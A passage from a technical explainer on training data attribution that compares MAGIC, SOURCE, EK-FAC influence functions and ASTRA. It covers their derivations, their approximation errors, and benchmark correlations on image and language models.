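A derivative describes the effect of changing an example's weight slightly from 1, but removing the example reduces its weight to 0. In the running example, if A has weight a, the final query loss is ½(0.25a − 0.5)². Its slope at a = 1 is −0.063, so linear extrapolation predicts that removing A raises the loss by 0.063. The actual rise is 0.094 because the curve gets steeper as a falls. For B, whose step was longer, the predicted rise is 0.313 and the actual rise is 1.094.

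Removals also interact. Without A and B, w stays at 0 and the loss is 1.969 higher than in the original run. The true effects of removing each one alone add up to only 1.188, so even a method that predicted both exactly would underestimate the effect of removing both if it added them together.

Both errors should grow with the amount of data removed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, full MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. On the fine-tuned language model it stayed above 0.99, so the straight-line approximation can hold over a wider range when training changes a model less.

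Another error arises during training because the factors use Hessians from the original run, but the run without the example passes through other parameters, where the curvature may differ. The running example doesn't have this error because its losses have the same curvature everywhere. Hara and colleagues' error bound for non-convex losses can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps, but it requires suitably small learning rates and simplifying assumptions about training.

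### Optimisers, learning rates and remaining steps

Deng and colleagues measured how these errors build up. They first had to adapt the SGD formula to AdamW. Leaving out an example's gradient shifts the parameters at that step under SGD, but under AdamW it also changes the running averages, which alter the direction and size of later steps. Their method, AdamW-influence, tracks the change through the parameters and both averages. The table lists the GPT-2 correlations mentioned earlier alongside those for other models and shows how the correlations depend on the learning rate.

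| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for the right optimiser improved the estimate in every case, but a high learning rate could still ruin it. On a small MNIST network, nearly all of the remaining error came from predicting the parameter shift, and little came from treating the query loss as linear. Errors also accumulated over the training steps that followed an example's use. For examples used near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

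When a developer selects data during training, predicting further ahead captures more of an example's effect but makes the prediction less reliable. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate by its predicted effect on validation loss K steps later. On MNIST, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

### A full pretraining run

MAGIC's best results come from a small image classifier and from fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. They trained GPT-2-style models on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic, then tested them on addition followed by multiplication, a sequence of operations that the training data did not contain.

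For a model with 86 million parameters, the calculation failed over the full run of 30,518 steps. The backward-moving gradient, the counterpart of u, grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the run. That is well beyond the range of 32-bit numbers, so 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Lee and colleagues then capped the size of this gradient as it passed back through the training steps. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, neither clearly different from chance. These results don't directly test the exact derivative, because a cap at one step also shrinks the scores of all earlier examples relative to later ones.

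Shorter calculations without this problem are more informative. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints, trained for a limited number of steps, and attributed the result only to the data in those steps. With 256 blocks of text per batch, the LDS for the 86-million-parameter model was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Batch size also made a large difference, and the experiments don't fully separate its effect from that of the number of steps.

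On a model with 152 million parameters, four 100-step windows gave median scores of 0.86 to 0.99. The lowest median came from the window in which the model was starting to solve the test problems. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored at most 0.21 in the windows where Lee and colleagues tested it.

Differentiating through only a window of training steps cannot measure what earlier data contributed. This matters less for data selection, which aims to improve the next stretch of training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) therefore learns weights for training data by differentiating through short segments instead of the whole run.

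Even accurate scores may apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different batch sizes, optimisers or damping, the rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Scores from runs with different seeds agreed no better. The scores can differ this much and still be correct, because each estimates the effect of removing data from its own run.

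Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts appeared at over twice their expected rate among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks while the model was learning. To find out whether these types helped overall, Lee and colleagues removed each one and continued training for eight epochs. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Part of this effect may come from format, because only the worked examples were written like the test.

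## Approximating the whole run from a few checkpoints: SOURCE

Exact differentiation has to recreate every state of the run and repeat the work for each query, and its scores may not carry over to another run on the same data. SOURCE ("segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation") approximates the derivative from a few checkpoints. Bae and colleagues designed it to estimate the removal effect averaged over runs, because the effect in a single run can be noisy and peculiar to that run.

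### From single steps to segments

SOURCE starts from the same sum as SGD-influence: a shift of (step size / b) × ∇L(z) for every step that used the example z, multiplied by I − step size × H for each later step. It estimates the average of this sum over random data orders, for a fixed starting point. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Average over the batches that might contain z. If each batch is a random draw of b examples from n, z appears in it b/n times on average. Every step then counts with weight step size / n, and the exact position of z drops out.
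2. Cut the run into segments. A shift that arises in one segment passes through all the later ones. Treating the segments as statistically independent turns the average of a product into a product of averages.
3. Within a segment of K steps, replace the step size, the Hessian and the gradient on z with their averages η, H and g, and treat the steps as independent of one another. Passing through the segment then multiplies a shift by (I − ηH)ᴷ, which is close to the matrix exponential exp(−ηKH) when the steps are small.
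4. Add up the shifts that arise within the segment. They form a geometric series, whose sum is (1/n) × (I − (I − ηH)ᴷ) × H⁻¹g. The same exponential replaces the power here.

Each segment therefore needs only an average gradient and an average Hessian, which SOURCE estimates from the checkpoints in that segment. The final score is

removal effect ≈ ∇L(query)ᵀ × sum over segments of (what later segments preserve × what the segment contributes)

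with the query gradient taken at the end of training.

### Two functions of curvature

Both parts of the formula act separately on each eigenvector of H, a direction in which the loss has curvature σ. In that direction, a later segment multiplies an existing shift by the preservation factor, exp(−ηKσ). A segment's own contribution is g/n multiplied by the contribution factor, (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ. The table gives both factors for a segment of 100 steps with step size 0.1, so ηK = 10.

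| Curvature σ | Preservation factor | Contribution factor | Influence function, 1/σ | Damped influence function, 1/(σ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |

In a steep direction, later steps quickly undo any disturbance, so the effects of earlier segments disappear. The contribution settles where the gradient from z balances the gradient from the rest of the data. An influence function describes the same balance, so it and SOURCE both give 0.1 at σ = 10.

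In a shallow direction, curvature barely reduces the contribution factor, which approaches 10, the sum of the step sizes in the segment. An undamped influence function gives 100 at σ = 0.01 because it assumes that training continued until the parameters had converged even in this direction, which would take far more than a hundred steps.

With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore close to an influence function with damping 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 in this example. The damped formula is at most 23% below the exact factor at any positive curvature. Analysts usually have to tune the damping by hand, but in SOURCE the length of training and the step size determine it. The remaining difference is that SOURCE averages gradients and Hessians over the run, while an influence function uses those from the end of the run.

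EleutherAI, the research group that develops the Bergson library, describes the method in *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)* as roughly an influence function averaged over several checkpoints. This is a fair summary for one segment. With several segments, the description omits the preservation factors, which reduce the influence of early data in steep directions.

### Data from an earlier training stage

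The preservation factor also lets SOURCE attribute a model's behaviour to one stage of its training. Suppose a model trains on one dataset and then on another. Each stage becomes a segment, and a first-stage example's contribution is multiplied by the second stage's preservation factor. SOURCE computes that example's gradients only at first-stage checkpoints, and n is the size of the first dataset.

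With the step size and length used in the table, the second stage erases almost all of a shift in directions where its own loss has curvature 1, but keeps 90% of it where the curvature is 0.01. SOURCE can therefore account for catastrophic forgetting, unlike an influence function computed on the pooled data.

### EK-FAC and the cost of the Hessian

The full Hessian is far too large to store, so Bae and colleagues approximate it in SOURCE with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the network as linear in its parameters. It also ignores interactions between layers and, within each layer, treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at that layer's outputs.

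Each layer's curvature matrix then factors into two smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces one matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million each. Combining the eigenvectors of the smaller matrices gives those of the large one, and EK-FAC re-estimates the eigenvalues from the data. SOURCE can then apply its two functions to each eigenvalue.

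The Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses, so the exponentials don't grow. With ηK = 10, a curvature of −1 would multiply a shift by about 22,000.

SOURCE also needs adjusting for optimisers other than plain SGD. For SGD with momentum of 0.9, Bae and colleagues multiply the step size by 10, because momentum makes each gradient's total effect about ten times larger. AdamW rescales the update to each parameter separately, so the rescaled Hessian no longer has the EK-FAC form. Bae and colleagues therefore use a cruder, diagonal approximation inside the exponential and keep EK-FAC for the inverse.

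SOURCE needs curvature factors and training gradients at every checkpoint, so it takes roughly as much compute as running an EK-FAC influence function once per checkpoint. A faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, which reduces this to roughly one run per segment.

SOURCE also requires the checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps. As Quirke and colleagues point out, developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters, so outsiders can apply SOURCE to their own fine-tuning of such a model but not to its pretraining.

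### Tests against retraining

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image and text classification, and language modelling, with models of 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They normally used six checkpoints in three equal segments, and most of their LDS results are for subsets containing half the data.

With checkpoints from only one run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. The table gives the scores for a small network trained on about 10% of FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The last column averages each method's scores over ten training runs, except for TRAK, which combines models in its own way.

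| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TRAK compresses gradients by random projection before applying a formula similar to an influence function. Hydra follows every training step but sets the Hessian to zero, so it treats every shift as permanent. Its low score suggests that following the training steps helps little without the curvature, which determines which shifts last.

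Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with influence functions that had almost no damping (10⁻⁸), while SOURCE in effect has damping built in. Part of SOURCE's lead may therefore come from better damping rather than from following the training run. However, damping alone does not explain why three segments usually did better than one.

Averaging over ten runs helped most of the stronger methods. SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, where the model was ResNet-9, a convolutional network.

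Bae and colleagues also tested whether removing the top-ranked examples would change a prediction. They chose 100 test examples that the model classified correctly on all five seeds. For each one, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained on three seeds and checked whether the model now got the answer wrong on average. They did this on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, RTE and a two-stage task with rotated digits. Removing the examples SOURCE chose caused more errors than removing those chosen by the other methods, even on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the LDS result because the removal test depends only on the top of the ranking, while the LDS adds up the scores of half the dataset.

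### Unfinished and two-stage training

SOURCE's advantage was larger where influence functions are least justified. In one experiment, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten in the earlier tests.

Networks also violate other assumptions of influence functions, so this result alone doesn't show that incomplete training was the cause. Linear and logistic regression give a cleaner test because their losses are convex. After three epochs, SOURCE with one segment outperformed influence functions on both. The gap narrowed with further training, as expected if incomplete training had caused it.

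In the two-stage tests, one network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees and then digits rotated by 30 degrees. Another learned to classify cartoons, photographs and sketches and then art paintings. The queries came from the second stage, and the task was to predict how removing first-stage data would change the network's behaviour on them. Across the unfinished and two-stage settings, SOURCE with one run typically beat the other methods even when they used ten runs.

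### Bergson's comparison on GPT-2

Quirke and colleagues compared SOURCE with MAGIC by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They retrained 400 models and measured the correlation between predicted and actual losses on 50 queries. They also included TrackStar, which uses a single checkpoint and compresses the gradients to handle very large datasets.

| Method | LDS (rank correlation) | Pearson correlation |
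|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The interpretation of the gap depends on whether the retrained models shared a seed, because MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular run and SOURCE predicts an average across runs. Quirke and colleagues don't say whether they fixed the seed, but they very likely did, since they followed Ilyas and Engstrom's setup and Bergson's trainer is deterministic. The trainer removes an example by setting its loss weight to zero, which leaves the data order and the batches unchanged.

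MAGIC's score of 0.979 supports the same conclusion. Vary and colleagues measured seed noise for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Their results imply that if the seeds varied, with half the data removed and one retraining per subset, even a perfect predictor of average effects would reach a Pearson correlation of only about 0.85. Removing less data would lower that limit further.

The test therefore probably favours MAGIC, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Quirke and colleagues report that their SOURCE score is comparable to that of Bae and colleagues, who averaged the retrained language models over five seeds. SOURCE thus seems only moderately accurate on its own target too. A more direct check would score SOURCE against one seed and then against an average of many. The data may already exist, since EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state*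 provides a separate bank of retrained models for each seed.

SOURCE does not always need less compute than MAGIC either. EleutherAI's *Bergson Documentation* estimates that EK-FAC influence functions take as much compute as one to two training runs. With six checkpoints, SOURCE would then take as much as 6 to 12 runs, which is more than MAGIC needs for a single query. MAGIC may also be more accurate in that case. SOURCE uses compute more efficiently when there are many queries, because they can share the curvature factors and training gradients.

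### ASTRA: correcting the curvature estimate

Some of SOURCE's error comes from EK-FAC's simplifications, which are fixed, so more computation can't remove that error. An older iterative method can in principle reach the exact product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient by repeatedly correcting a guess using Hessian products on random batches. However, it can take thousands of iterations because it converges slowly in directions where the loss has low curvature.

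*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the two in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC estimate and uses EK-FAC to rescale each correction, so the estimate converges much faster along shallow directions. ASTRA usually needed fewer than 200 iterations.

The gain was largest for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the LDS of influence functions averaged over several runs rose from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, for example that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. These assumptions may also be why SOURCE lost its lead on CIFAR-10.

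To improve SOURCE, ASTRA replaces the contribution factor with the damped inverse from the table's last column, which an iterative solver can compute. It uses EK-FAC for the preservation factor, since the researchers found no evidence that computing this factor more accurately helped. Each query needs one extra solve per segment. ASTRA improved both SOURCE and influence functions in almost all the settings tested.

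Accuracy in shallow directions mattered a great deal. Restricting influence functions to the steeper directions lowered the LDS substantially. Stopping the iterative solver early has a similar effect, because it adds damping of 1/(solver step size × number of iterations). The length of training is related to damping in the same way in SOURCE.

### When gradients change quickly

SOURCE's averages can hide large changes within a segment. Suppose the gradient on z is 1 for the first 50 steps of the segment in the table and 0 for the last 50, because the model has learned z by then. In a direction with curvature 1, using a single segment with the average gradient of 0.5 gives a contribution of 0.5 (leaving out the factor 1/n). But the last 50 steps would erase nearly all of the shift produced by the first 50, and splitting the segment in half gives 0.007, about one seventy-fifth as much. In a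 direction with curvature 0.1, the relative error is much smaller, because one segment gives 3.2 and two give 2.4.

SOURCE also has trouble when an example's gradient changes sign within a segment. In the running example, the gradient of A's loss goes from −1 at the start to 0.75 at the end. If SOURCE uses one segment and averages the gradients from the start of each step, it estimates a removal effect of +0.059 for A. If it uses only the final checkpoint, it estimates −0.059. The true average effect is −0.031. Two steps are far too few for SOURCE's averages to be reliable, but the choice of checkpoints can also matter in a long run if a gradient changes sign in this way.

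The independence assumption is also only approximate. Neighbouring steps start from similar parameters, so their gradients and Hessians are correlated, and SOURCE neglects this.

Bae and colleagues expect the approximation to work least well for the pretraining of large transformers, where gradients and curvature may change drastically. Using more segments would help, but each needs at least one checkpoint and adds computation. They divided their runs into equal segments and suggest that future versions could place the boundaries where the gradients or the Hessian change.

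Using more segments would not fix every error in SOURCE. Because the Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative curvature, the preservation factor can never exceed 1, so in SOURCE's approximation later training can shrink a shift but not enlarge it. SOURCE would avoid the numerical overflow in Lee and colleagues' pretraining run because it leaves out the growth that caused it.
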